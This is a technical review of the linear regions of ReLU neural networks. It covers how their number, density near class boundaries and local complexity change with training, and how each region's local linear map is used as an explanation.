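The deep and shallow networks have similar numbers of regions, as Hanin and Rolnick's theory predicts for random weights. By contrast, the folding construction would give the same four layers at least 35.9 million regions with two inputs. However, training lasted only ten epochs on an easy task, so the weights may not have moved far from their random starting values.

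The last column approaches 4, 6, 8 and 10. Gaines and Bi explain this by proving that, for almost all weights, a region in d dimensions has at most 2d neighbours on average, the same number as a cube in a grid, however wide or deep the network is.

The proof adds neurons one at a time. Suppose a new neuron in the last layer cuts k regions in two. This adds k regions and k faces, which are the flat pieces of the new boundary inside the old regions. The boundary may also cut old faces in two, and each cut adds another face. The k pieces have dimension d − 1, so by the same theorem one dimension lower, they have at most 2(d − 1) edges each on average. Each edge is shared by two pieces and is where the boundary cuts one old face, so there are at most (d − 1)k cuts. The neuron therefore adds k regions and at most dk faces. Since every face has a region on either side, the average number of neighbours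 cannot rise above 2d.

Gaines and Bi also measured the largest number of boundaries one has to cross to get from one region to another. Their upper limit is (m + 1)^L for L layers of at most m neurons, regardless of the number of inputs. For four layers of 16 neurons, the limit is 83,521, but the measured value was about 81 with two inputs and about 71 with five. They recommend measuring how far apart two regions are by the number of crossings rather than the Hamming distance, because a path may have to cross the same bent boundary more than once.

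They then looked at where real data lie in three networks: one for MNIST, one for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and one that predicts Californian house prices from eight numbers. For the two image classifiers, they studied only the last layers, taking five or ten hidden values as the input. In all three networks, regions that held training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, and so more than the average region.

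This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because large regions tend to have more faces and are also more likely to contain any given point. In the standard model of random lines in a plane, the average region has four sides, but the region containing a given point has almost five on average. A fair comparison would therefore use regions that contain random points. However, Gaines and Bi found that the data in the MNIST network gradually came to lie in regions with more neighbours during training, and sampling alone does not obviously explain this.

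The comparison has two further weaknesses. For CIFAR-10 and the house prices, Gaines and Bi stopped the search after eight million regions, all around the starting point. The house-price network has one layer of 128 neurons, so the exact formula gives about 1.5 trillion regions, of which the search covered roughly one in 190,000. The MNIST search was complete, but its five inputs are ReLU outputs and cannot be negative, so no image could fall in some of the "empty" regions.

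### Effects of the training method and the task

*Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) is an early study of trained networks. According to Qi and colleagues' summary, networks trained with different optimisation techniques had substantially different regions even when their test accuracy was similar.

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) extended the comparison to training without labels. They trained the same network in seven ways and used SplineCam to find its regions on a plane through three images from different classes. Three of the methods used class labels. One was ordinary classification, and the other two, triplet loss and SupCon, train the network to give similar outputs for images of the same class and dissimilar outputs for images of different classes.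 The other four methods used no labels. SimCLR and MoCo train the network to give similar outputs for altered versions of one image and dissimilar outputs for different images, while SimSiam and BYOL train only for similarity between altered versions of one image. The table also includes results for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format as MNIST.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions |
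|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SupCon | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| MoCo | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
| BYOL | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised methods reach accuracy comparable to supervised ones with far fewer regions. The best example is SimCLR, which finished with 83.5 percent accuracy and 4,297 regions. SupCon already had 7,200 regions when it reached about the same accuracy. But on MNIST, MoCo had more regions than triplet loss and was much less accurate. The results also have no error bars, so only the large differences mean much.

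They also measured the area and elongation of the regions. Self-supervised regions were on average 2.4 times as large on MNIST and 3.8 times as large on Fashion-MNIST. These averages add little to the region counts, because the average area on a fixed slice is the total area divided by the number of regions. Average elongation hardly varied, from 0.74 to 0.80 on MNIST, on a scale where 0 is round and values near 1 are very elongated. But they calculated elongation from the width and height of an upright box around each region, so a thin sliver along the diagonal gets the same score as a square. The average number of sides, which should be almost exactly 4, was between 3.52 and 3.57 for every method. Many boundaries may have met at the same points, but it seems more likely that the processing lost some corners.

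An experiment by Muthivhi and van Zyl suggests that region counts could give early warning of a training failure. SimSiam can fail by giving all images nearly the same representation, and they provoked this by removing a part of the network that normally prevents it. After about 150 training steps, only 5 percent of the initial regions remained. The usual warning sign, a shrinking spread of the representations, began to appear only around step 400.

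Qi and colleagues changed the task instead of the training method. They trained a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons on random points with random labels, and counted every region in the square from −1 to 1. Before training there were about 1,151 regions. After 50,000 epochs, the averages were as follows:

| Training points | Regions |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 3,152 |
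| 2,000 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 41 |

Each neuron that switches somewhere in the square adds at least one region, so with 41 regions, at most 40 of the 96 neurons still switched there. Larger training sets left fewer regions even when the number of weight updates was similar. After 300,000 to 350,000 updates, the network had about 2,400 regions with 200 points and 44 with 10,000, so the drop isn't explained by larger sets having more updates per epoch. The choice of optimiser did affect the count. With 5,000 points, a simpler optimiser left 962 regions after 10,000 epochs and the standard one left 452, both below the starting value.

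In the table, the number of regions rises and then falls as tasks get harder, although Qi and colleagues describe this as a loss of regions. With 10,000 points, the network also failed to form a useful decision boundary. This suggests that a network needs many regions to memorise random labels, but if it cannot memorise them, it does best by giving nearly the same answer everywhere, which takes very few regions. Humayun and colleagues saw the rise on a task their network could learn. They trained identical networks to reproduce a simple and a convoluted outline, and the network trained on the convoluted one divided the plane visibly more finely. A low count may therefore mean that the task was easy or that the network failed at it.

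The small error margins that Qi and colleagues report also call for some caution. Across five random seeds, the count before training had a standard deviation of at most 3. Counts from independently drawn weights would normally vary much more, so the runs probably started from the same weights.

### Sources of error

The simplest way to count regions is to run a grid of points through the network and count the different patterns, but this misses any region that falls between the points. On the toy line, points at x1 = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 find only three of the first four regions, because none lies between 0 and 0.3. A finer grid helps in two dimensions, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Wei, Qi and colleagues warn in *AffineLens* that sampling may systematically miss small regions near decision boundaries, which are often of most interest.

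A grid's undercount doesn't always invalidate a comparison between networks. Muthivhi and van Zyl used a grid on a two-dimensional toy dataset and found 9,232 regions for a classifier and 3,602 for a network trained by self-distillation, the family of methods that includes SimSiam and BYOL. A grid mainly misses small regions, so it probably missed more of the classifier's, and the true difference may be larger.

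Exact methods can miss regions too, because computers round numbers. For a single layer of 16 neurons, the formula gives 697 regions with three inputs and 6,885 with five. Gaines and Bi report averages of 696.80 and 6,884.87, so some of their searches probably missed a region. The loss is negligible here, but a search that moves from neighbour to neighbour could also miss any regions it can reach only through the missed one. Single-layer networks are a good test for any new program, since the formula gives the correct count.

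Rounding affects measurements of a region's shape more than counts of regions. Humayun and colleagues measure elongation as the largest distance between two corners of a region divided by the smallest. Their averages range from 140 million to about a billion, which means that some regions have two corners that nearly coincide. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits, too few to tell such corners apart, and SplineCam needs double precision for most of its calculations. Because some values are so extreme, a median would be more informative than an average.

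Two-dimensional slices can also include many points that don't resemble real data. Every point on a plane through three images of digits is a weighted blend of them. Near the corners of the triangle they form, the blend resembles a real image, but in the middle it looks like three overlaid digits, and outside the triangle at least one image has a negative weight. Muthivhi and van Zyl centre their slices on the point equally far from all three images, so much of what they measure is probably unlike any real digit. Qi and Wei avoided MNIST for this reason, arguing that two dimensions cannot represent such data well.

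A slice also shows only cross-sections of regions. It may cut through only the corner of a huge region, so a small polygon doesn't imply a small region. When a network has hundreds of inputs, a slice crosses only a minute fraction of its regions. Humayun and colleagues found that their statistics varied little between randomly oriented slices through the same point, and suggest that one slice may be enough to describe the area around that point. That supports using slices to compare local region density, but it doesn't make the blended images in a slice more realistic.

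Finally, small networks may be poor models of large ones. The largest complete counts above come from networks with 64 neurons and five inputs, where neurons greatly outnumber inputs. In an image classifier with 784 inputs and 1,000 neurons, no region can have more than 1,000 neighbours, so the average number of neighbours cannot come close to the limit of 1,568. For networks of realistic size, exact measurement is feasible only along lines, on slices and immediately around chosen inputs. Findings from complete lists are therefore most credible when they concern a quantity we can also measure along a line, such as the number of boundaries crossed.

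## Whether region boundaries gather where the class changes

If regions follow meaning, training should place more boundaries between dissimilar inputs than between similar ones. Black and colleagues predict this for two reasons. First, when a layer represents features in superposition, one active feature also slightly activates the directions of others, and ReLUs can remove this interference if their boundaries lie between the features. Second, ReLUs can fold the space so that classes that no hyperplane could separate become separable in a later layer, which requires boundaries near where the classes meet.

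The decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, is not a region boundary, so the prediction isn't true by definition. Suppose the toy network assigns an input to class A when g is above 0.25. In the region with pattern 1101, the class changes along the line x1 + x2 = 0.75, where no neuron switches. Neurons switch at x1 + x2 = 0.5 and x1 + x2 = 1, but the class stays the same there. A network could also separate two classes with a single affine function and no region boundaries.

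### How many boundaries to expect before training

Inputs from different classes usually lie further apart than inputs from the same class, so even a random network may have more boundaries between them. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, work out how many to expect. Take the line through two inputs, let y be its closest point to the origin, and measure positions along the line from y, so that the two inputs are at s0 and s1. In a layer of n neurons with random Gaussian weights and biases, the expected number of switches between the inputs is about

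(n/π) · [arctan(s1/h) − arctan(s0/h)], with h² = |y|² + A/B.

Here A is the variance of a neuron's total at the origin, and B is the variance of its slope in any given direction.

For the first layer, the formula is exact. A neuron's total at position s is U + V·s, where U and V are independent normal variables with variances A + B·|y|² and B. The neuron switches at s = −U/V. This ratio has a Cauchy distribution, whose probabilities are differences of arctangents. For later layers, Özkan and Hirsch do a similar calculation inside each interval that the earlier layers create. They show that the random differences between networks average out as the layers get wider, so the formula becomes a good approximation.

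The expression in brackets is the angle that the segment spans when seen from a distance h. If all biases are zero, the viewpoint is the origin, and two inputs at right angles to each other as seen from there differ on average in the on/off states of half of the first layer's neurons, however far apart they are. Biases move the viewpoint further from the line, which makes the angle smaller. Under He initialisation, a common scheme that keeps signals at a similar size from layer to layer, A grows with each layer while B stays the same, so the switches of deeper neurons are more spread out.

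### What training changed

Özkan and Hirsch then trained networks on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which give 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 breast masses, 212 malignant and 357 benign. They split the data into training and test sets in ten ways and trained five networks on each split for 300 epochs. For each network, they located every switch along segments between test samples, before and after training. As a control, they did the same for segments between random points on the same scale as the data. They used the same segments before and after training, so segment length cannot explain any change.

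Before training, the formula was accurate. For networks with two layers of 64 neurons, it predicted 47.1 switches between two malignant samples and 71.0 between samples of different classes. The measured averages were 46.5 and 70.6. The untrained networks already had about 50 percent more boundaries between samples of different classes than between two malignant samples. If Özkan and Hirsch had examined only trained networks, they could easily have attributed this difference to training.

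Training widened the gap. The table shows the average change in the number of switches, with a breakdown by layer for the deeper network.

| Segment | Two layers of 64 | Three layers of 64 | Its first layer | Its second layer | Its third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant to malignant | −24.1% | −27.3% | −7.7% | −27.1% | −48.5% |
| Benign to benign | −22.5% | −25.9% | −7.6% | −26.1% | −45.1% |
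| Malignant to benign | +18.6% | +15.5% | +7.6% | +10.1% | +30.5% |
| Random control | −4.3% | −9.2% | 0.0% | −10.4% | −17.7% |

The changes along segments between real samples had the same sign in all 50 runs of each network. Both kinds of network classified about 97 percent of the test samples correctly.

The control's random points have no preferred direction, so the chance that a first-layer boundary separates two of them depends only on the boundary's distance from the origin. The zero for the control in the first layer therefore suggests that training left these distances much as they were and turned the boundaries so that more of them passed between the classes. Boundaries in deeper layers can also bend, which gives training more ways to rearrange them, and the effect there is several times as large.

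Changing the size of the initial biases or the length of training also left the direction of the effect unchanged. In wider networks, which Özkan and Hirsch tested on only one division of the data, the increase between classes could be small. With three layers of 128 neurons it was 5.9 percent, while the control fell by 14.9 percent. Training reduced the number of boundaries almost everywhere in that network, but not between the classes.

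These switches bend the network's output, unlike the switch of the extra neuron in the first section. Özkan and Hirsch counted the switches and the bends, and the two counts agreed in 159,094 of 159,100 measurements. They attributed the six exceptions to bends too slight for their test to detect. Their result therefore holds for linear regions as well as activation regions.

This is the clearest evidence that boundaries gather between classes, because it includes a baseline, a control and repeated runs. But it comes from one two-class dataset, and the ten divisions reuse the same 569 samples.

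### Density in an image classifier

Black and colleagues tested their prediction on InceptionV1, a much larger network. They recorded each image's activations at a late layer called inception5a. For each pair of images, they took the Hamming distance between the activation patterns from that layer to the output, then divided it by the ordinary distance between the two recorded activations to get a density. In the trained network, this density was lower for images of the same class than for images of different classes, but in an untrained network it was not.

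They describe the difference as small but significant. The p-value of about 4 × 10^−46 makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference. The density axis on their chart starts at 80 percent of the average, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The gap was wider in later layers, as Black and colleagues had expected. Two pictures of dogs may share few lines and curves, but both will contain fur and a dog's face, so a boundary in a late layer is more likely to concern something that matters for the class.

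Dividing by distance adjusts for the fact that longer segments usually cross more boundaries, but it can also bias comparisons between classes. According to the formula above, the expected count in a random network depends mainly on the angle between two inputs. If we double the length of both activation vectors, the angle stays the same and the distance doubles, so the density falls by half. Classes whose images produce weak activations could therefore appear to have dense boundaries for a reason unrelated to meaning. Özkan and Hirsch avoid this problem by comparing each segment with itself.

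The Hamming distance causes an error in the other direction because it does not count a neuron that switches on and then off again between two inputs. This probably happens more often over long distances. Activations of different classes tend to be further apart, so the true difference in density may be larger than reported.

The untrained network may also be a poor baseline. In another experiment, Black and colleagues noticed that their untrained InceptionV1 gave nearly the same output for different inputs. If the same happened here, many late neurons would have barely changed their activations from one image to another, and we could learn little about what training adds from the lack of a class difference.

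Black and colleagues also measured density along curved paths from the activation of one image to that of another. On a path through several classes in an early layer, density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed most often, but they call this trend "relatively weak". Averaged over 200 paths, density in early layers rose around the midpoint, which they take as a sign that the paths had left the range of typical activations. The class is likely to change around the midpoint between two images of different classes, but the activation there is also least like that of any real image, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

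### Class changes without boundaries

A related prediction of theirs was less successful. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number often changes the predicted class, even though it keeps their direction and so, on a simple view of features as directions, should keep their meaning. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, InceptionV1 classified it as a cheetah. They expected such changes to happen where boundaries are dense, in which case the boundaries would mark the range within which a direction keeps its meaning.

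In an early layer, the density of region boundaries did peak, about halfway between the original activation and the origin. Black and colleagues found a similar peak in every direction they tried, including random ones, but none in an untrained network. When they scaled activations up, the density fell, yet the class kept changing. They conclude that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range, and suggest that large activations can move a long way even if the network's local linear map hardly changes.

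The predicted class can change without crossing a region boundary. Inside one region, every class score is an affine function of the activations, so it changes at a constant rate as we scale them by a factor t. Suppose the score for "cougar" is 2t + 1 and the score for "cheetah" is 3t. The network predicts "cougar" below t = 1 and "cheetah" above it, although no neuron has switched. Two scores can cross in this way whenever their offsets differ. We should also expect a low density of boundaries far from the origin, because each neuron in the next layer switches at most once along a ray from the origin, and that layer adds no boundaries after the last switch.

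The predicted class can therefore change along a stretch that crosses no region boundaries. The class scores change at constant rates there, and even a slow change can alter the prediction over a long enough distance.

### Local complexity during training

The experiments so far compare pairs of inputs. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, instead measure how many boundaries lie close to a single input. They call this its local complexity and estimate it as follows:

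1. Choose P random directions at right angles to one another, usually 25.
2. Step a small distance r from the input both ways along each direction. This gives 2P corner points.
3. Run the corner points through the network.
4. Count the neurons that are on for some corner points and off for others.

For example, take the point (0.3, 0.4) in the toy network, with steps of 0.25 along the two axes. The corner points are (0.55, 0.4), (0.05, 0.4), (0.3, 0.65) and (0.3, 0.15). Only the second-layer neuron changes state among them, so the local complexity is 1. The third neuron's boundary is 0.21 away, but the estimate misses it because it lies in a diagonal direction, where the diamond formed by the corner points reaches only 0.18. The estimate therefore depends on the directions chosen, and averaging over many inputs with random directions reduces this effect.

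In deep networks, the corner points can also become badly distorted in later layers. Humayun and colleagues found little distortion for r up to 0.014 and mostly used 0.005. They checked their estimates against exact region counts from SplineCam at 20 stages of training, and the two followed the same trend.

They used the measure to study grokking, in which a network begins to do well on new data long after it has learned to fit its training data. They report a similar delay with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Many networks became resistant to these alterations only long after they had learned to classify ordinary test images well.

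In these experiments, local complexity around the data usually fell at first, rose until the network had fitted the training data, and then fell again. In a network with 200 neurons per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the final fall began after about 10,000 training steps, roughly when the network's resistance to adversarial examples began to improve.

Local complexity also fell around random points in the final fall, so it was unclear where the boundaries had gone. Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to compute the regions on planes through three training images, and found that boundaries had collected near the decision boundary, which they call region migration. In a related network late in training, they counted the regions in four windows of equal area. The two windows near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and the two further away contained 33,273 and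 32,018.

That is about three times the density, a much larger effect than in InceptionV1. But four windows are a small sample, and the network was unusual because Humayun and colleagues had multiplied its initial weights by eight to induce grokking. The decision boundary on such a plane also runs through blends of digits rather than real digits.

The timing differs between the two studies of trained networks. On the breast-cancer data, about 60 percent of the increase in boundaries between classes came in the first 20 epochs, and the number within each class fell from the start. In the MNIST experiments, boundaries first accumulated around the data and moved away only much later. Both results can be true, because local complexity counts boundaries in a tiny neighbourhood of each input, while a segment counts them over the whole distance between two inputs. Boundaries might crowd around individual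 training images while the network memorises them, even as the total number between images of the same class falls. Nobody seems to have made both measurements in the same network.

### When the migration fails to appear

Humayun and colleagues found an exception in networks with batch normalisation, a standard technique for training image classifiers. It shifts and rescales each neuron's total according to its average and spread over a batch of training data, which tends to place the neuron's boundary in the middle of the data. Networks with batch normalisation had higher local complexity and did not become resistant to adversarial examples late in training, or did so only after a long delay. In a large classifier trained on ImageNet, local complexity around test images kept rising. The version of InceptionV1 that Black and colleagues used also has batch normalisation, which may be one reason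 they found such a small difference between classes.

A later study shows why it's risky to treat a sign of grokking as its cause. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, a task on which grokking normally occurs. They trained on half of the possible sums but always kept pairs such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 in the same half. With this one change, performance on the other half did not improve in any of ten runs. The training loss still showed the sudden spikes that earlier researchers had associated with grokking, and another supposed indicator appeared weakly.

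Tian and colleagues did not measure local complexity, so their result doesn't refute the account of Humayun and colleagues, who saw region migration in a network that learned modular addition successfully. But it suggests a good test, which is to look for migration in a network that never generalises. If migration occurs there too, it cannot be sufficient for grokking.

de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, fit these observations into a broader picture, in which networks first fit their data quickly and then slowly discard irrelevant detail. Their own experiments track how much information a layer retains about the input and don't measure regions. "Compression" also describes only part of what happens to the boundaries, which become sparser around the data but denser near the decision boundary.

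Humayun and colleagues say they do not know why boundaries first accumulate around the data and then move away, or why this happens so late. They suggest that the boundaries end up between classes because a classifier's output has to change quickly there and can stay nearly flat elsewhere, and a piecewise linear function needs more pieces where it curves than where it is flat.

### Simpler representations and robustness

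Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, turn local complexity into a quantity about which they can prove theorems. They add a little random noise to every bias and ask how much boundary surface to expect per unit of volume around an input. The answer is approximately a sum over neurons, in which each neuron contributes the average of

(steepness of its total) × (probability density of its noisy bias at the value that would make it switch here).

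A neuron counts for more if it is close to switching or its total changes quickly as the input moves. The sum leaves out neurons that can't affect the output, such as the toy network's first-layer neurons wherever the second-layer neuron is off. Averaging this sum over the data gives the local complexity of the whole network.

Patel and Montúfar relate local complexity to how simple a network's representations are. They measure simplicity by each layer's local rank, which is the average number of independent ways the layer's totals can change when an input moves slightly. They prove that a low local rank in every layer puts a low upper limit on local complexity, provided that the neurons are not too steep. In networks trained to map one set of random vectors to another, the correlation between local rank and local complexity was 0.85, 0.96 and 0.99 in the second, third and fourth layers.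 The relationship was less clear on MNIST.

They also offer a partial explanation for the link with adversarial examples. Let TV be the average steepness of the network's output around the data. Apart from some terms that are usually small, they prove that

TV · L · c / C ≤ local complexity,

where L is the number of layers, c depends on the noise, and C is the most by which the later part of the network can magnify a small change. If C stays the same, low local complexity forces the output to be nearly flat around the data, and small alterations then have little effect.

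But C can change. When Patel and Montúfar started training with weights twice the usual size, local complexity and steepness both fell on MNIST. With standard initial weights, local complexity fell and resistance to adversarial examples improved, but steepness sometimes rose. They found that C had grown, so the theorem still held but no longer explained the improvement.

A flat output could also make a network look more robust than it is, because common methods for generating adversarial examples follow the output's slope and may fail when that slope is close to zero. Humayun and colleagues partly address this by testing a network against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, including one that does not use slopes. The network's resistance to these attacks also improved late in training.

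The two papers disagree about the effect of weight decay, a technique that keeps weights small. Patel and Montúfar find that more weight decay makes the final drop in local complexity happen earlier and leads to lower final values, as their theory suggests. Humayun and colleagues report that weight decay can hasten or delay the drop, depending on the amount, and that strong weight decay can prevent it. The networks and training settings differed, so neither result can safely be generalized.

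### What one boundary tells us

Even a reliable average effect may reveal little about a single boundary. In one run of the breast-cancer experiment, trained networks with two layers of 64 neurons had about 86 switches on a segment between classes and 35 on a segment within a class. If we take equal numbers of both kinds of segment and pick one of their switches at random, it will lie on a segment between classes 71 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent before training. Training therefore made the average switch somewhat more informative about class, but we could not infer from a single switch that the class changes there. Counting switches also gives a barely noticeable bend the same weight as a sharp one.

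Local complexity can fall even without meaningful classes. Humayun and colleagues trained networks on MNIST images with random labels, and local complexity still rose and later fell, although both the rise and the fall took longer when there were more images to memorise. Patel and Montúfar used random vectors with no classes, and local complexity still dropped late in training. In both cases, the network continued to simplify its function around the data after fitting it.

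Class labels are also much coarser than the features researchers hope to find inside a network. Malignant samples differ in many ways that might matter to a pathologist, but a network trained only to separate malignant from benign has little need to preserve those differences. In the third layer of the deeper breast-cancer networks, training removed almost half of the boundaries between malignant samples. We don't know whether the remaining ones mark real differences among tumours or are left over from the random starting weights.

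To find out, one would need data with several known features, such as images in which shape, colour and position vary independently. One could change a single feature while keeping the class and the size of the input change fixed, and compare the number of switches before and after training. If boundaries also gathered where features changed within a class, that would be much better evidence that regions correspond to meaningful features than any comparison based on class labels.

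## Reading the linear map of one region as an explanation

Counting boundaries shows where a network's formula changes but doesn't give the formula itself. For any single input, we can write the formula out in full, and several methods use it as an explanation of the network's output.

### From an input to its coefficients

An input's activation pattern determines both its local linear map and the inequalities that bound its region. We explain the output by reading the map's coefficients. Each coefficient is the change in one output per unit change in one input, and the inequalities define where the map applies.

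At (0.7, −0.2) in the toy network, for example, the output is x1 − 0.5. The coefficients of x1 and x2 are 1 and 0, so x2 has no effect as long as x1 > 0.5, x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1.

Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that the matrix of the map is the network's Jacobian, the table of its derivatives, and that each row is the gradient of one output. Standard software can compute the Jacobian without explicit masking. A saliency map displays the gradient of a class score as an image, so it shows one row of this matrix. The regional view also includes the map's offset and the inequalities that define the region.

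In a classifier, the important quantity is the difference between two classes' rows. Softmax, the usual last step, turns class scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A large coefficient in the row for "coat" therefore means little if the row for "pullover" has the same one.

A related method, gradient times input, multiplies each coefficient by the value of its input. At (0.3, 0.4), where the output is x1 + x2 − 0.5, this gives contributions of 0.3 and 0.4. They add up to 0.7, but the output is 0.2. The difference is the offset of −0.5, which doesn't belong to any single input.

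The offset can matter more than the coefficients. In *SpecXAI*, Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023) trained a network to compress and reconstruct images of rotated squares. When the network had biases, the offset produced most of the reconstructed square, and the matrix only corrected the edges. The offset also changes from region to region, so it carries information about the input that the coefficients don't show.

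### OpenBox

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turns this procedure into a method called OpenBox. Its explanations are meant to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning similar for similar inputs. OpenBox computes the map of every region that contains training data, and of other regions when new inputs fall in them. It also discards redundant inequalities and displays the coefficients of the rest as images, to show why an input falls in its region.

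OpenBox was tested against LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on altered versions of an input. The test used networks with only ten hidden neurons and two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, ankle boots against bags and coats against pullovers. On 600 test images per pair, OpenBox's predictions matched the network's exactly, while LIME's differed, by a large margin for coats and pullovers. OpenBox's exact match was almost guaranteed, because it computes its predictions from the network's own weights.

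The consistency result is more informative. For about half of the images, the nearest other image had exactly the same map, while LIME's explanations of neighbouring images were less alike. But half is not a high proportion for a network with so few neurons, and larger networks have far more regions.

The maps for coats and pullovers were also cluttered. Chu and colleagues therefore trained a second network with constraints that kept its weights non-negative and mostly zero. Its maps clearly highlighted collars and shoulders, and its test accuracy was 86.7 percent, compared with 86.8 percent for the first network.

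One region of this second network contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its map classified 89.4 percent of them correctly. Chu and colleagues compare this to a "divide and conquer" strategy, in which the network sets aside a few awkward images so that a linear map can separate the rest. But most of the improvement over logistic regression seems to have come from finding a better linear classifier, not from dividing up the images. Applied to all 8,000 images, the region's map would get at least 88 percent right, even if it failed on every image outside the region. Logistic regression, which is also a linear classifier, reached only 84.7 percent.

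In this network, setting the pixels with the largest OpenBox coefficients to zero changed the predictions more than doing the same with LIME's. This is good evidence that OpenBox's coefficients identify important pixels, but the network is almost a single linear classifier.

### Aletheia and the merging of regions

Sudjianto and colleagues built Aletheia, a toolkit that treats a trained network's local linear maps much as a statistician would treat a set of regressions. For each region, it lists the number of training examples, the spread of their outcomes, and the map's accuracy inside the region and on the whole training set.

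These diagnostics showed that most regions contained very few records. The roughly 7,900 credit records used to train a network with four layers of 40 neurons fell into 7,423 regions. In 98.2 percent of these regions, there was only one record or all records had the same outcome. Sudjianto and colleagues consider the linear maps of such regions unreliable. The maps may well be unreliable as estimates of what affects credit risk, but they are exact descriptions of the network because they are computed from its weights, not from the few records in each region.

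Aletheia can merge the regions as follows:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of each region, using the average of its training examples as its centre.
2. Merge neighbouring regions with similar coefficients and offsets until a chosen number of groups remains.
3. Absorb groups with few examples, for instance fewer than 30, into the nearest large group.
4. Fit a new linear or logistic regression to the training data in each group.

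The table shows how many regions contained training data in one run, followed by average test results over 100 runs. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Data | Regions | Network | Merged models | Average number of merged models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional wave (squared error) | 64 | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 10.3 |
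| Concentric circles (AUC) | 530 | 0.917 | 0.872 | 9.4 |
| Boston house prices (squared error) | 155 | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 4.0 |
| Credit records (AUC) | 7,423 | 0.800 | 0.805 | 1.6 |

On the credit records, one or two regressions did as well as a network with thousands of occupied regions, which is useful to know when choosing a model. But the last step fits the regressions to the recorded outcomes rather than to the network's outputs, so the merged models are new models, and their accuracy doesn't show that they explain the network. Testing that would require measuring how often they agree with the network, especially where the network is wrong.

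The same applies to the main case study, on home loans. A network with two layers of five neurons had 62 regions, which Aletheia merged into three, and the test AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.839. The largest group contained about 85 percent of the loans. Of the other two, one consisted mainly of defaults and the other mainly of repaid loans. Sudjianto and colleagues could check each group's model against business knowledge, for example that a higher credit score should lower the risk of default. This check is valuable if a bank uses the three new models, but a bank that keeps the network should check the original 62 maps.

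Sattelberg and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of MNIST images shared a local map with another image, even in simple networks. They clustered the maps separately for each of the ten outputs and replaced each map with the average of its cluster, without refitting to the labels. With ten clusters per output, accuracy fell from 96.0 to 92.3 percent for a network with one hidden layer, from 99.1 to 96.6 percent for Inception-v3, a much deeper network, and from 98.9 to 81.7 percent for ResNet-152, another deep network. The maps therefore have a lot in common, but how much depends heavily on the network.

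### Other architectures and recent uses

Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, extend the formula for the local map to graph convolutional networks, which process data arranged as a network of connected points, and to networks that work on multidimensional arrays, treating ordinary convolutional and recurrent networks as special cases. The extension works because convolution is a matrix multiplication with repeated weights. It doesn't cover networks that multiply the outputs of two layers, such as the LSTM, a common recurrent network, because fixing the on/off states there leaves products of inputs, so the formula is no longer linear.

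They also connect local maps with SHAP, a popular method that replaces inputs with reference values in every combination and averages the effect of restoring each one. If all these combinations lie in the same region, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its actual and reference values.

With 784 pixels there are 2^784 combinations, but we only need to check one for each inequality that bounds the region. In that combination, every pixel takes whichever of its two values comes closer to violating the inequality. If this combination satisfies the inequality, all the others do too. The condition is therefore easy to check, but in a large network an image and its reference will hardly ever meet it.

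Researchers still use local maps. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) presents an algorithm that translates a whole network into a list of regions and their linear functions. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reads the coefficients from sparse networks, which have fewer connections to explain. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) bases a fairness analysis on the local linear model of an input.

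### Zero coefficients for inputs that matter

At (0.8, 0.6), the toy network's first three neurons are all on, and the output is 0.5. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output to 0.1, and setting x2 to 0 lowers it to 0.3. But both coefficients of the local map are zero, so reading the map as an explanation would wrongly suggest that neither input matters.

The map is correct for small changes. The nearest region boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 1, at a distance of 0.28, and the output stays constant up to there. If we reduce x1 from 0.8, the output doesn't change until x1 reaches 0.4, and then it falls as fast as x1 does. The output is saturated at the starting point, meaning that the inputs have already raised it to its maximum and slightly reducing either one has no effect.

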